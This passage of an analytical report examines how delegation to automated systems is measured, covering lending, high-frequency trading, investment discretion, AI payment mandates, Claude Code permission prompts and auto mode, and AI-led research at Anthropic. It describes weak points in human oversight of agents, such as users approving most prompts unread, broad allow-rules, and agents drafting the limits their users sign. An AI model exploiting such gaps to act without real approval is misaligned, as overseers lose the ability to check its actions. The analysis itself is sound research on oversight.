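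The automated share of Upstart's loans fell by a point while the number of automated loans grew by more than half. Upstart originated 613,305 loans in the first half of 2025 and 983,370 in the first half of 2026, so automated loans rose from about 564,000 to about 895,000. Loans that needed its staff rose from about 49,000 to about 89,000. These figures are rough because Upstart rounds the percentages and includes credit-line draws in its loan totals. Upstart says the percentage can fluctuate with the mix of loans, so the models may not have lost authority over any type of loan.

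Upstart's models also work within limits set by investors and lenders. In the first half of 2026, institutional investors bought 61% of the money lent through its marketplace, and partner banks and credit unions kept or bought 31%. Their programmes have different objectives and target returns, which affect the price of each loan. An investor who accepts a target return has made a real decision, but it applies to thousands of loans at once and does not determine whether a particular applicant gets a loan. Upstart counts the decision on each loan as the model's, which seems right because a different model with the same target would lend to different people.

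Stricter rules would remove several kinds of loan from the 91%:

- Upstart's wording concerns involvement that it requires. A borrower might phone with a question and get help from an employee, and the loan could still count. A rule based on what actually happened would exclude it.
- Following car and home loans to funding, instead of stopping at approval, would remove those that need a person in between. Suppose car and home loans make up 10% of loans, all of them need a person before funding, and Upstart counts 40% of them as automated. Removing them would take four points off the rate and leave 87%.
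- Many car buyers get their loans at dealerships that use Upstart's software. If involvement by any company's staff counted, a loan that a salesperson helped to arrange would drop out.

These stricter rules measure how much work people still do. A rule based only on the credit decision would better measure who has authority, and might raise the figure, but Upstart doesn't publish the data needed to apply it.

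### High-frequency trading

Exchanges record every order to buy or sell a share, including those the sender cancels a moment later. High-frequency trading (HFT) firms use computers to send large numbers of orders and hold shares for very short periods. MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, treats trading as high-frequency only if the system places orders "without human intervention for individual trades or orders" and meets conditions on fast connections and message rates. This matches the no-sign-off definition, under which a limit on the firm's total position does not make its trades human decisions.

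An exchange's log doesn't show whether a person intervened, so researchers have to infer it. In *High-frequency trading activity in EU equity markets*, Bouveret, Guillaumie and colleagues (2014) measured high-frequency trading (HFT) in two ways for the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's market regulator. Both measures used the same data on trading in 100 stocks from nine countries on 12 venues during May 2013. The data contained about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, most of which placed, changed or cancelled orders.

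The firm method used a list of companies whose main business was high-frequency trading (HFT). The list was compiled from websites, newspaper articles and industry events, and sometimes the advice of supervisors. It included 20 of the 394 groups that traded, and everything those 20 did counted as HFT.

The speed method was based on how long each order lasted before the sender changed or cancelled it. If the quickest 10% of a group's changes and cancellations in a stock took less than 100 milliseconds, all the group's trading in that stock counted as high-frequency. A group could therefore be high-frequency in one stock and not in another.

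| Share counted as HFT | Value traded | Number of trades | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm method | 24% | 30% | 58% |
| Speed method | 43% | 49% | 76% |
| Both methods agree | 19% | 25% | 55% |
| At least one method | About 48% | About 55% | About 78% |

The last row sums figures that Bouveret and colleagues report separately. Most of the gap comes from investment banks, which made up 22 points of the 43%. The firm method leaves out a bank's fast trading desk because HFT is not the bank's main business, while the speed method can count all of the bank's trading in a stock, including slow orders for clients, because one desk is fast.

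ESMA's lower bound of 24% and upper bound of 43% are estimates, and each could be too high or too low. On Borsa Italiana, the Italian exchange, the firm method used for the lower bound gave 25%, more than the speed method's 20%. On the Spanish exchange, where no HFT firm was a direct member, the firm method gave 0% and the speed method 32%. Lowering the speed method's cut-off from 100 milliseconds to 50 reduced its result to 37%, and raising it to 500 increased it to 60%.

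Whether trading was measured by money or by orders changed the result more than the choice of method did. By the firm method, high-frequency trading (HFT) made up 24% of the value traded and 58% of the orders, a difference of 34 points, while the difference between the methods was 19 points. HFT firms make smaller trades and cancel more of their orders, so counting orders gives great weight to decisions that were reversed in less than a second without producing a trade.

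The methods can even show opposite trends in HFT. A German law on HFT came into force on 15 May 2013, midway through the sample. HFT's share of value traded on Deutsche Börse then fell from 23% to 19% by the firm method but rose from 34% to 36% by the speed method. Bouveret and colleagues saw no clear pattern, and two weeks of trading on each side of the date is too little to establish one.

Neither method was designed to measure delegation. Both would probably miss an algorithm that chose a pension fund's shares once a day with nobody checking, although it would affect the fund's future far more than a program that adjusts a price 20 times a second.

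#### Algorithmic trading and newer estimates

The EU's wider category, algorithmic trading, covers slower software too. In February, ESMA (2026) issued a non-binding briefing to national regulators. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading counts as algorithmic if an algorithm determines any individual parameter of an order, even if a person intervenes. Sending an order to a venue and processing it after the trade do not count. According to a copy of the text on RegAlert, neither does software that only tells a trader about an opportunity, unless the trader then uses an algorithm to execute the order.

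For example, a fund manager decides to buy 50,000 shares in a company and lets software spread the purchase over an afternoon, choosing the times and perhaps the prices. On ESMA's reading, this is algorithmic trading, because one parameter set by a machine is enough. Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence ESMA supervisory briefing* lists the selection of an execution strategy among ESMA's examples. The GDPR's "solely" has nearly the opposite effect, since a person's meaningful involvement can remove a decision from the count.

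CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* reports that ESMA regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception. If so, the share of professional trades counted as algorithmic would approach 100% but would show little about how much the algorithms decide. The fund manager's 50,000-share order would count the same as one that a model initiated, priced and sent.

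Newer figures for HFT itself are scarce. Finextra's *HFT activity accounts for 22% of EU equity volume* describes another ESMA report from around the time of the 2014 study, which put HFT at about 22% of value and 60% of orders. WatersTechnology's later *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* still gave 24% to 43% for Europe, and just over half for the US. In April, ESMA (2026) published an analysis of European share trading from 2022 to 2025, but its main findings concern where shares trade, including that 75% to 80% of volume passes through order books.

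No later study appears to have repeated both methods on the same data across the EU, so the usual range comes from a single month in 2013. EU rules have since defined a high message rate as at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across all the instruments a firm trades on a venue. A count using that definition would give a third figure.

### Discretionary authority over investments

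The clearest rule on limits applies to American investment advisers. Those registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) report the assets they manage on Form ADV, a public document. An adviser has discretionary authority over an account if it can decide which securities to buy and sell for the client. If it also manages the account continuously, it reports the account's full value as discretionary, whatever limits the client has set.

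Suppose a pension fund gives an adviser $100 million to invest, on condition that it buys only European shares, avoids tobacco companies and puts no more than 5% in any one company. The adviser reports authority over the full $100 million. Its client brochure has to describe the limits that clients can place on that authority, but these limits don't reduce the amount it reports. A bank that gave an AI agent the same instructions, but didn't count trades made within limits set by a person, would report that it had delegated nothing.

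The American approach is reasonable because the conditions rule out some trades but leave the adviser to choose among the rest. The adviser could lose a large part of the $100 million without breaking any of the conditions, so the whole account is the right measure of how much money depends on the adviser's judgement.

It works badly when the limits leave almost no choice. If the pension fund instead told the adviser to copy an index of 500 companies, the adviser would still report $100 million, even though the index would determine nearly every purchase. Fund researchers measure the difference with active share, which compares the weight of each holding in the portfolio with its weight in the index:

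Active share = ½ × the sum of |weight in portfolio − weight in index|

A perfect copy of the index scores 0%, and a portfolio that shares no holdings with it scores 100%. At 20%, about $20 million of the $100 million reflects choices that depart from the index. The same method would work for an AI system whose limits imply a default. A firm could calculate what a simple rule would have done within those limits and count only the decisions that differed, much as the lender in the earlier example could count the credit lines set exactly at its cap.

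An approval step can also move money between categories on Form ADV. If the client must agree to each trade, the account is not discretionary. The adviser reports it in a separate column, provided the adviser makes recommendations on a continuing basis and arranges the trades the client accepts. The whole account is therefore left out of the discretionary total even if the client approves every recommendation without reading it, and the no-sign-off definition would exclude it too.

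The Securities Exchange Act, a separate US law, defines investment discretion more broadly, to include a person who in fact makes the decisions even though someone else is responsible for them. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's real authority. Neither definition distinguishes between decisions made by people and by software. A service that invests customers' savings entirely by algorithm reports its discretionary assets in the same column as a firm whose staff pick every share.

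### Purchases by AI agents

Payment companies are now writing rules for purchases that an AI agent makes after the customer has left. In September 2025, Google, with more than 60 other organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), an open specification. It relies on mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital records that let a shop or bank check what the customer agreed to.

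In the version that Google first published, the process depends on whether the customer is present. If she is, the agent assembles a cart with exact items and a price, and she signs it. If she won't be, she signs an intent mandate beforehand, setting conditions such as the product, a maximum price and an expiry date. The agent can then buy without asking her again, although a shop that is unsure what she wanted can insist on her confirmation. In one of Google's examples, an agent buys concert tickets as soon as they go on sale. A further record, the payment mandate, shows the bank and card network that an agent took part and whether the customer was present.

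The records would make delegated decisions easy to count, but the result would again depend on the counting rule. Suppose a customer signs one intent mandate that lets an agent spend up to $150 a week on groceries. Over 12 weeks, the agent shops once a week and spends $1,500 in total. In the same period, she signs three carts herself, worth $900 in total.

| Rule for counting | Calculation | Share delegated |
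|---|---|---|
| Purchases without a signed cart | 12 of 15 | 80% |
| Money spent without a signed cart | $1,500 of $2,400 | 62.5% |
| Customer's signatures that leave the choice to the agent | 1 of 4 | 25% |
| Purchases outside any signed limit | 0 of 15 | 0% |

A fifth rule could follow Form ADV and count the authority an agent has instead of how much of it the agent uses. The agent could choose to spend up to $1,800 on groceries, so this rule would count $1,800, even though the agent spent $1,500.

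The three signed carts may not be the customer's decisions either if the agent had already narrowed several hundred pairs of running shoes to one.

Like other limits, intent mandates vary in how much choice they leave the agent. A mandate for two tickets to a named concert at face value leaves very little, while one for a week's groceries leaves far more. A payment company could measure this by saving the number of offers that met the conditions when the agent bought. If only one offer did, the customer's instruction settled the purchase, but if 400 did, the agent chose. The signed records include the conditions and the purchase but don't have to include the offers the agent passed over. Lists of commands that a coding agent may run without asking have a similar gap.

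The customer may not have set the limit herself, either. Under AP2, the agent writes the text of the intent mandate, including its understanding of her request, and she signs it. If she asks for "something decent for the weekend" and the agent writes "wine, up to $80 a bottle", her signature approves a limit that the agent proposed. Whether a count should credit her with every purchase inside the limit would then depend on whether she read the mandate.

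## Usage logs of AI agents: approvals, interruptions and unattended actions

The records of lending, trading and content moderation mostly concern older software, but companies that make AI agents also keep logs. Anthropic published figures from its own logs in February 2026. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* draws on the company's public API, which businesses and developers use to build Claude models into their own software, and on Claude Code, its coding agent.

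Agents on the API work for thousands of customers, but Anthropic cannot reliably tell which requests belong to the same job, so it counts tool calls, which are individual uses of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message. In Claude Code, Anthropic can follow whole sessions, but nearly all the work is software development. Some of the study's percentages are shares of tool calls and others are shares of sessions or turns, so readers cannot add them together.

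### Tool calls on the API

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Privacy rules kept its researchers from reading the customers' records, so they had Claude classify the calls. Claude received each call's context, including the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far, and judged whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action. The researchers checked its judgements against internal data where they could. Anthropic also uses Claude to rate how much of the company's own research work Claude leads.

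On these ratings, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. In 73% of calls, a person appeared to be in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

When the researchers checked by hand, Claude was nearly always right that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. One reason is that a transcript can contain a person's words although nobody is steering the agent, for instance when an agent moderates messages that users have written. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds, so its figure of 73% of calls involving a person implies that at least 27% did not.

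That 27% is based only on the context Claude received. Some of it may be unclear cases, because Claude could answer that the context didn't settle a question. A person may also have checked the agent's work outside that context, in the customer's own software.

The share without human sign-off is probably well above 27%, because being in the loop "in some way" is a much weaker condition than approving an action. A developer who types a request and waits while the agent makes 30 tool calls could count as involved in all 30 without having approved any.

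The two headline percentages also give a rough range for within-limits execution. On Claude's ratings, between 7% and 27% of calls ran under some restriction with nobody apparently involved. The share is 7% (the 80% with a safeguard minus the 73% with a person involved) if every call that involved a person came from an agent with a safeguard, and 27% if every call without a visible person had a safeguard.

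About 8,000 of the calls, or 0.8%, were irreversible actions. Even if all of them were among the 27% with no visible person, they would be only 3% of that group, which is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried mainly about permanent damage. But Claude judged each call separately, so the 0.8% would not include harm that built up over many small, reversible steps, or a decision whose effects came later, such as an analysis that led a manager to close a branch.

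Anthropic also had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how far the agent was acting independently of explicit instructions, and then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Trading cryptocurrency for profit scored 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk, though Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real or simulated. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy, although it involves far less choice than trading. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Anthropic gave Claude no fixed criteria for each point on the scale, and considers the scores useful for comparing actions but not precise measurements.

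#### Simple and complex tasks

A person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run). The share with no visible person was 33% on complex tasks, about two and a half times the 13% on the simplest ones.

Anthropic offers two explanations. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence. Anthropic cannot test the second explanation on the API because it cannot measure how long each user has been using it.

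The overall figure depends on the mix of tasks. If half of all calls came from the simplest tasks and half from complex ones, 77% would involve a person. If complex tasks rose to 80% of calls, the figure would fall to 71%, even if no customer changed how it supervised either kind of work. A reader who saw the 73% fall could not tell from the total alone whether customers were supervising their agents less or giving them harder jobs.

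### Sessions and interruptions in Claude Code

During the study, Claude Code by default asked users to approve actions such as changing a file or running a command. Users could switch to full auto-approval, which let the agent proceed without asking. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share passed 40% by about 750 sessions.

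Under the no-sign-off definition, every action in an auto-approved session counts as delegated, so experienced users delegated at least twice as often as new ones. But this comparison counts sessions, which differ in length. Suppose experienced users run 100 sessions, 40 of them auto-approved with 50 actions each and the other 60 with 20 actions each. Auto-approved sessions would then contain 2,000 of the 3,200 actions, or 62.5%. Auto-approved sessions could plausibly be longer because an agent that doesn't have to stop for approval can take on longer jobs.

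Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, though it adds that some users may be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. Differences between users may also contribute. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time Anthropic published the study had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have been more willing to let it run from the start, and those who disliked supervising it may have stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

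The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Anthropic divides a session into turns, each running from when Claude starts work to when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. People with around 10 sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users around 9%. Anthropic concludes that users move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary, and argues that being able to intervene makes oversight effective.

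Someone who watches an agent and can stop it can veto its next action, much as at level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. A count of actions taken without sign-off does not include this veto power, so the count and the scale reflect different views of delegation.

The interruption rate is weak evidence of how many users are watching. An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention during that turn, but the other 91% of turns could include both satisfied users who were watching and users who were away. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

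Many interruptions also have little to do with disagreement. Claude classified 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions as supplying missing technical context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user had already received enough help. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they step in with context or corrections in about 3% of turns (32% of the 9% they interrupt).

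How easily a person can intervene depends on how long the agent runs. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, short enough for a user to sit and watch. Turns at the 99.9th percentile of length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. A 45-minute turn lasts as long as 60 median turns, but it counts as one turn in the interruption rate.

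#### Questions from the agent

In Claude Code, Claude also paused to ask for clarification, and did so more often than users interrupted it. It paused more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Claude most often paused to offer the user a choice between proposed approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

When Claude pauses to ask the user questions, a log would record the answers as human decisions, although Claude chose the questions and wrote the options. Anthropic considers these pauses an important form of oversight but accepts that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

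Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If each intervention counts as a human decision, people made about 40% fewer decisions per session. If the sessions also grew longer, the human share of all choices fell by more than 40%.

### Approval of permission prompts

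Claude Code users nearly always approve its permission requests. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, and two figures are too few to show a trend.

Counting each approval as a human decision includes many choices in which people changed almost nothing. Of 200 prompts, users would reject 14 at a 7% rejection rate and 6 at a 3% rate, but the count would be 200 human decisions in both cases. A low override rate doesn't show how many of the approvals a user actually judged.

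Anthropic accepts that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands, but takes the 97% as a sign that many users click without reading. It cited the figure to recommend a feature that removes most of the prompts, so it had a reason to prefer that interpretation. Independent research gives Anthropic's view some support. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that 47.7% of respondents believe they read permission requests carefully. One participant described clicking through repeated prompts without looking closely, and another sometimes turned the prompts off.

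Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, about 13 times the rate for individual permissions. Since they are evidently willing to refuse the agent, it is harder to argue that they approve commands out of general deference. But the difference in rates doesn't show that they skip reading the commands, because a plan contains many more choices that a sensible person might dispute.

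The share of decisions delegated also depends on the unit counted. If a user rejects a first plan, approves a revised one, and lets the agent carry it out in 50 steps without further prompts, a count of plans would include two human decisions and no delegated ones. A count of actions would include 50 delegated decisions, although the user had settled the approach and perhaps most of the steps. If the plan was specific enough to determine the steps, they are like the copies of a video that software deletes after a moderator has judged the first.

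### Automatic checks and permission in advance

Companies have begun to replace some approvals with automatic checks. In March 2026, Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which "Claude makes permission decisions on your behalf", according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A separate model reviews an action before the agent takes it and either allows or blocks it. Since 14 August, new Claude Code sessions on the individual and team plans have started in this mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another. In October, Anthropic said it would extend the default to most of its other apps on those plans.

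Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, has a similar feature that is also the default for new users. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, the company's own account by Gomes and McPeak, reports that the check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. A block often leads the agent to try something else, and the user is interrupted at least once in only about 7% of chats.

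Most actions run without a check because someone has permitted them in advance. Claude Code permits a built-in list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, and in auto mode it also lets the agent edit files inside the user's project folder. Users can add their own rules. Gomes and McPeak report that sandboxes and lists of permitted commands already cover many actions at Cursor. A sandbox keeps the agent's work separate from the rest of the computer.

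An invented example shows how this affects the count. An agent attempts 1,000 actions. Lists and an isolated environment cover 800, and the other 200 need permission. If a user answers the prompts, they approve 186 (93%). If an automatic check answers them instead, it blocks 8 (4%).

| What counts as delegated | User answers the prompts | Automatic check answers them |
|---|---|---|
| Actions that no person approved | 80% | 99.2% |
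| The same, plus all actions that a person approved | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Actions that no person approved and no list or isolated environment covered | 0% | 19.2% |

Under the no-sign-off definition, the switch to an automatic check increases the delegated share by 19 points. If the user had been approving everything without reading it, the share under the rubber-stamp definition would hardly change, because that definition already counted those approvals as delegated. A study comparing Claude Code logs from before and after August 2026 could therefore find a large increase in delegation or almost none, depending on the definition.

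In the last row, anything on a list counts as the decision of whoever wrote the list. This is reasonable for a rule that permits one harmless command, but much less so for the rules many users write. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about five points every five weeks. Nearly all of them had a rule that permits any command, or one that Anthropic considers equivalent in practice. The limits these users set exclude so little that the agent makes the choices, as with Alice's $50,000 of trading.

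A quarter of interactive sessions also start with permission prompts switched off. Some of those users may be working in an isolated environment, which protects them in place of the prompts. Several participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* preferred agents to stay within a particular file or folder, and judged the same permission differently depending on its scope and setting. A log that records only "prompts off" would put a cautious user in a well-isolated environment in the same category as one who had given the agent access to everything.

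*Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) uses another unit, the loop specification, which is a set of written instructions for an agent that works in repeated cycles. In a public collection of these loops, 36% included a step for human approval, mostly for actions that were destructive, financial, external or on a live system. Counted by loop, 64% had no such step. Weighting the loops by stakes would presumably lower that figure, because the approval steps were mostly placed where mistakes would do the most harm. These figures describe only the published specifications, and somebody running a loop could add or remove an approval step.

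### Automation and augmentation in the Economic Index

The most widely quoted figures on delegation to Claude come from the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the model. Claude classifies a conversation as automation if the user gives little or no input beyond asking for the task, and as augmentation if the user and the model work on it together.

Automation covers two patterns. In a directive conversation, the user asks for something, such as "translate this document", and takes the result. In a feedback loop, the user sends back corrections or results, as when someone asks for an edited email and then wants it "more casual". Augmentation includes conversations in which people develop something in stages, learn about a subject or ask Claude to check their work.

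Anthropic's first report, in February 2025, classified 43% of conversations as automation and 57% as augmentation. By September 2025, automation had reached about half on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. In January, Anthropic (2026) reported 45% automation and 52% augmentation for conversations from November 2025. The remaining 3% presumably fitted neither group. Augmentation then rose slightly to 53% in February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

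#### Businesses on the API

In September 2025, Anthropic found automation patterns in 77% of business use of the API, against about 50% on Claude.ai. Part of the gap probably comes from how businesses use the API. If a retailer's software sends each customer review to Claude for a label, no user is there to discuss it, so almost every transcript will look directive. Someone at the retailer may still read the labels before acting on them.

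The Index's 77% automation share is compatible with the autonomy study a few months later, in which Claude classified up to 73% of API tool calls as having a person in the loop. The Index classifies whole transcripts by how much the user contributes after the first request, while the autonomy study looks at single tool calls and accepts almost any sign of a person. A developer who gives an agent one instruction and takes the result could count as automation in the Index and as human involvement in the study. Someone could therefore quote the 77% to argue that businesses have handed their work to AI, or the 73% to argue the reverse.

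Automation on the API then fell sharply in the February 2026 data. PPC Land attributes this to a change in how the reports classify workflows. If that is right, the figure could have dropped without businesses taking back any authority from Claude.

#### From few prompts to full delegation

The share of directive conversations on Claude.ai rose from 27% to 39% in the eight months before the September 2025 report. *Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) described this as "directive task delegation" and as users entrusting Claude with more autonomy. Anthropic's web page for the Index explains the split between augmenting and automating as whether people prefer to collaborate with Claude or delegate to it. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* then reported that more users were trusting Claude to complete entire tasks.

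Each step fairly paraphrases the one before, but the meaning changed along the way. Claude had classified how much the user contributed to a conversation, while the news report described how far users trusted Claude with their work. Readers could easily conclude that people handed over a whole job, including its decisions, in two out of five conversations.

A directive conversation shows much less than that. Someone who asks for a translation, reads it and decides whether to send it has delegated the translating but kept the decision to send. In a chat, Claude's answer usually has no effect until the person uses it, so the definition that counts only decisions made without human sign-off would exclude most of these conversations. The person may also have divided up a larger task and asked Claude for one small piece.

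The opposite error is also possible. The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial worked through their choices in conversation with the agent, which would probably count as augmentation, but they chose the agent's preferred method 86% of the time.

#### The scale in the June 2026 edition

The latest edition keeps the distinction between automation and augmentation, and Anthropic (2026) also rates, from 1 ("none") to 5 ("extreme"), how much Claude decides for itself. The rating depends on how many choices a task leaves open. Translations, calculations and simple questions and answers score lowest, because the request largely determines the answer. Building websites, games and presentations scores highest.

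The split classifies Anthropic's own example, "Translate this document", as automation, but on the five-point scale translation is among the tasks that leave Claude the least to decide. The scale comes closer to what "decision" means, and it resembles the earlier suggestion of counting how many offers a shopping agent could have chosen from.

Sessions in Claude Code score 0.37 points higher on average than conversations in chat and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two-thirds of the difference comes from people giving Claude more freedom on the same kinds of output. For example, the median blog post takes 13 rounds of exchange in chat or Cowork and a single prompt in Claude Code. The rest of the difference comes from a different mix of outputs. The gap narrows to 0.26 points among sessions that ran on Anthropic's Sonnet models, so how much people delegate seems to depend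 on the product as well as on the model.

This kind of average can't be turned into a share of decisions because the five points, like the ten levels of automation, are ranks. A rise of 0.37 could come from a few sessions in which Claude decided nearly everything or from many in which it decided slightly more.

### Limits of the logs

All the Anthropic figures cover a single provider's models, and the best data on supervision come from one coding product. Agents built on other models may have different defaults, and the change of August 2026 shows how much a default can matter. Programmers can test an agent's output, compare it with the previous version and undo it, so their willingness to let agents run may not carry over to lawyers or doctors. The API sample mixes real work with tests, and Anthropic believes that several of the riskiest groups of actions were security evaluations.

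The logs also stop before a person reviews the finished work. A team may let an agent run unattended for an hour and then have an engineer read every line of the code before the team uses it. If the decision that matters is whether to accept the code, the engineer makes it, and the unattended actions were only preparation. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that developers now judge both the code an agent produces and the actions it takes along the way, and that researchers have mostly studied the two separately. It is not known whether people who review code carefully also look closely at permission requests.

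Such reviews may not be thorough, either. Earlier research cited in the paper found that developers struggled to review unfamiliar code from agents and sometimes relied on passing tests as evidence that it worked. Time is another constraint. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Yet agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* People at Anthropic were still making many decisions, but they could not have reviewed all of the output.

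Counting individual tool calls gives most weight to jobs that need many of them. Suppose a person approves both steps in each of nine short tasks, and an agent completes a tenth task alone in 182 steps. Unattended work then makes up 91% of tool calls (182 of 200) but only 10% of tasks. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work such as software development, in which an agent edits files again and again. Software accounted for nearly half of all tool calls, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* took its headline from that figure. An agent that approves an insurance claim with two tool calls would count for far less than one that spends an afternoon fixing a website, even if the claim was the more important decision.

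## How AI companies count the research work led by AI

Anthropic measures its own research and development (R&D) by rating whole tasks instead of tool calls, and published the results in September 2026 in *Measurements for Understanding the Pace of AI Development Inside Frontier Labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI R&D work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude either collaborates with staff or leads on more than 90% of the work, but it does not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured. A journalist could present any of these figures as the share of research that Anthropic delegates to AI.

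The 90% of work on which Claude collaborates includes the 26% it leads. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, wrote that Claude leads 26% of R&D and "also collaborates" with staff on about 90% of their work, as if the two were separate. Claude collaborates without leading on at least 64% of the work, and is less involved in less than 10%.

### The scale from AL0 to AL5

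Anthropic took its six automation levels from the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) is a first attempt to list the tasks involved in building AI. It is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks people do in them. O\*NET is too broad for tracking AI research. For example, one task it lists for computer scientists, analysing problems and developing solutions involving hardware and software, describes almost everything an AI engineer does.

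Epoch AI's researchers compiled more than sixty tasks from earlier studies and their own brainstorming, and grouped them into six categories that follow the research cycle. One category covers operations, such as watching a training run for faults or keeping large clusters of chips working. The researchers split a task if AI would plausibly automate its parts at very different times. They then rated how far current AI systems automate each task, from 0 to 5.

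| Level | What the AI system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, for example by looking things up or polishing text | Work much as before |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Drive most of the task and review everything |
| AL3, collaborates | Large parts of the task, under close direction | Make the choices and fit the parts together |
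| AL4, leads | Most of the task, from a high-level request | Supervise, correct the course and approve the outputs |
| AL5, autonomous | The whole task | Little or nothing |

A person still approves the result at AL4, so the share of work delegated under the no-sign-off definition depends on what counts as one decision, as it does for plans and commands in Claude Code. If a decision is a finished task, only AL5 work counts as delegated, and Anthropic's share is zero. If a decision is a step within a task, most AL4 work contains many delegated decisions, and much AL3 work contains some.

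The scale has no level for a person who approves a result without looking at it. Anyone rating a task from written records would see the approval and put the task at AL4, even if the person had not read the result. Under the rubber-stamp definition, the delegated share of finished tasks is therefore between zero and 26% if people judge all work below AL4, and higher if they also accept AL3 work unread.

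The levels also measure who does the work more than who has authority over it. If a director decides to cancel a project and then asks Claude to write the report explaining why, the report could reach AL4 even though Claude had no influence over the cancellation. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company as "delegating a growing share of AI development" to AI systems. The 26% supports that claim better if delegating means handing over labour than if it means handing over decisions.

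### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes how Anthropic measured the share of its AI R&D led by Claude in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 R&D tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It arranged them in a tree of 542 entries, 378 of which were the most specific categories. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI they used, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the levels of AI use.

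Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method across companies, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Errors in Claude's ratings could skew the figure either way. In Anthropic's study of API tool calls, Claude sometimes reported a person's involvement where there was none, and the same mistake here would make the 26% too low. But staff may be more likely to post on Slack about Claude's successes than about the hours they spent correcting it, which would make the figure too high. Anthropic could test for these errors by asking employees to rate some of the tasks without seeing Claude's ratings.

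A small change in how strictly tasks are rated would change the share a lot, because so much of the work is just below the threshold. If Claude had rated one in ten of the AL3 tasks as AL4, the share it leads would have been about 32%. Epoch AI's researchers call their own ratings "quite subjective", and two careful people could easily disagree about whether someone is directing a task closely or only supervising it.

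The share also depends on the weighting. A 26% share could mean about 3,900 of the 15,000 tasks or about 98 of the 378 most specific categories. These could be very different amounts of work, since staff might fix failing tests hundreds of times a month but choose the next model's design once. Weighting tasks by the hours they would take a skilled person would give another result.

### Work that AI adds or removes

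A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to the idea of a "fraction of work done by AIs" because AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff at a laboratory led all 100 of its tasks in February. By August they still lead the same 100, but Claude also leads 35 small analyses that nobody would have bothered to do before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, although staff have not handed over any of their tasks.

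In October 2025, a post on Redwood Research's blog argued that engineers would probably be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI lets people easily generate a lot of very low-value code.

The share can also miss automation. Epoch AI's researchers note that AI systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can communicate with each other in other ways. A company that stopped writing memos for this reason would have less work in its records, and the memos would not count as automated.

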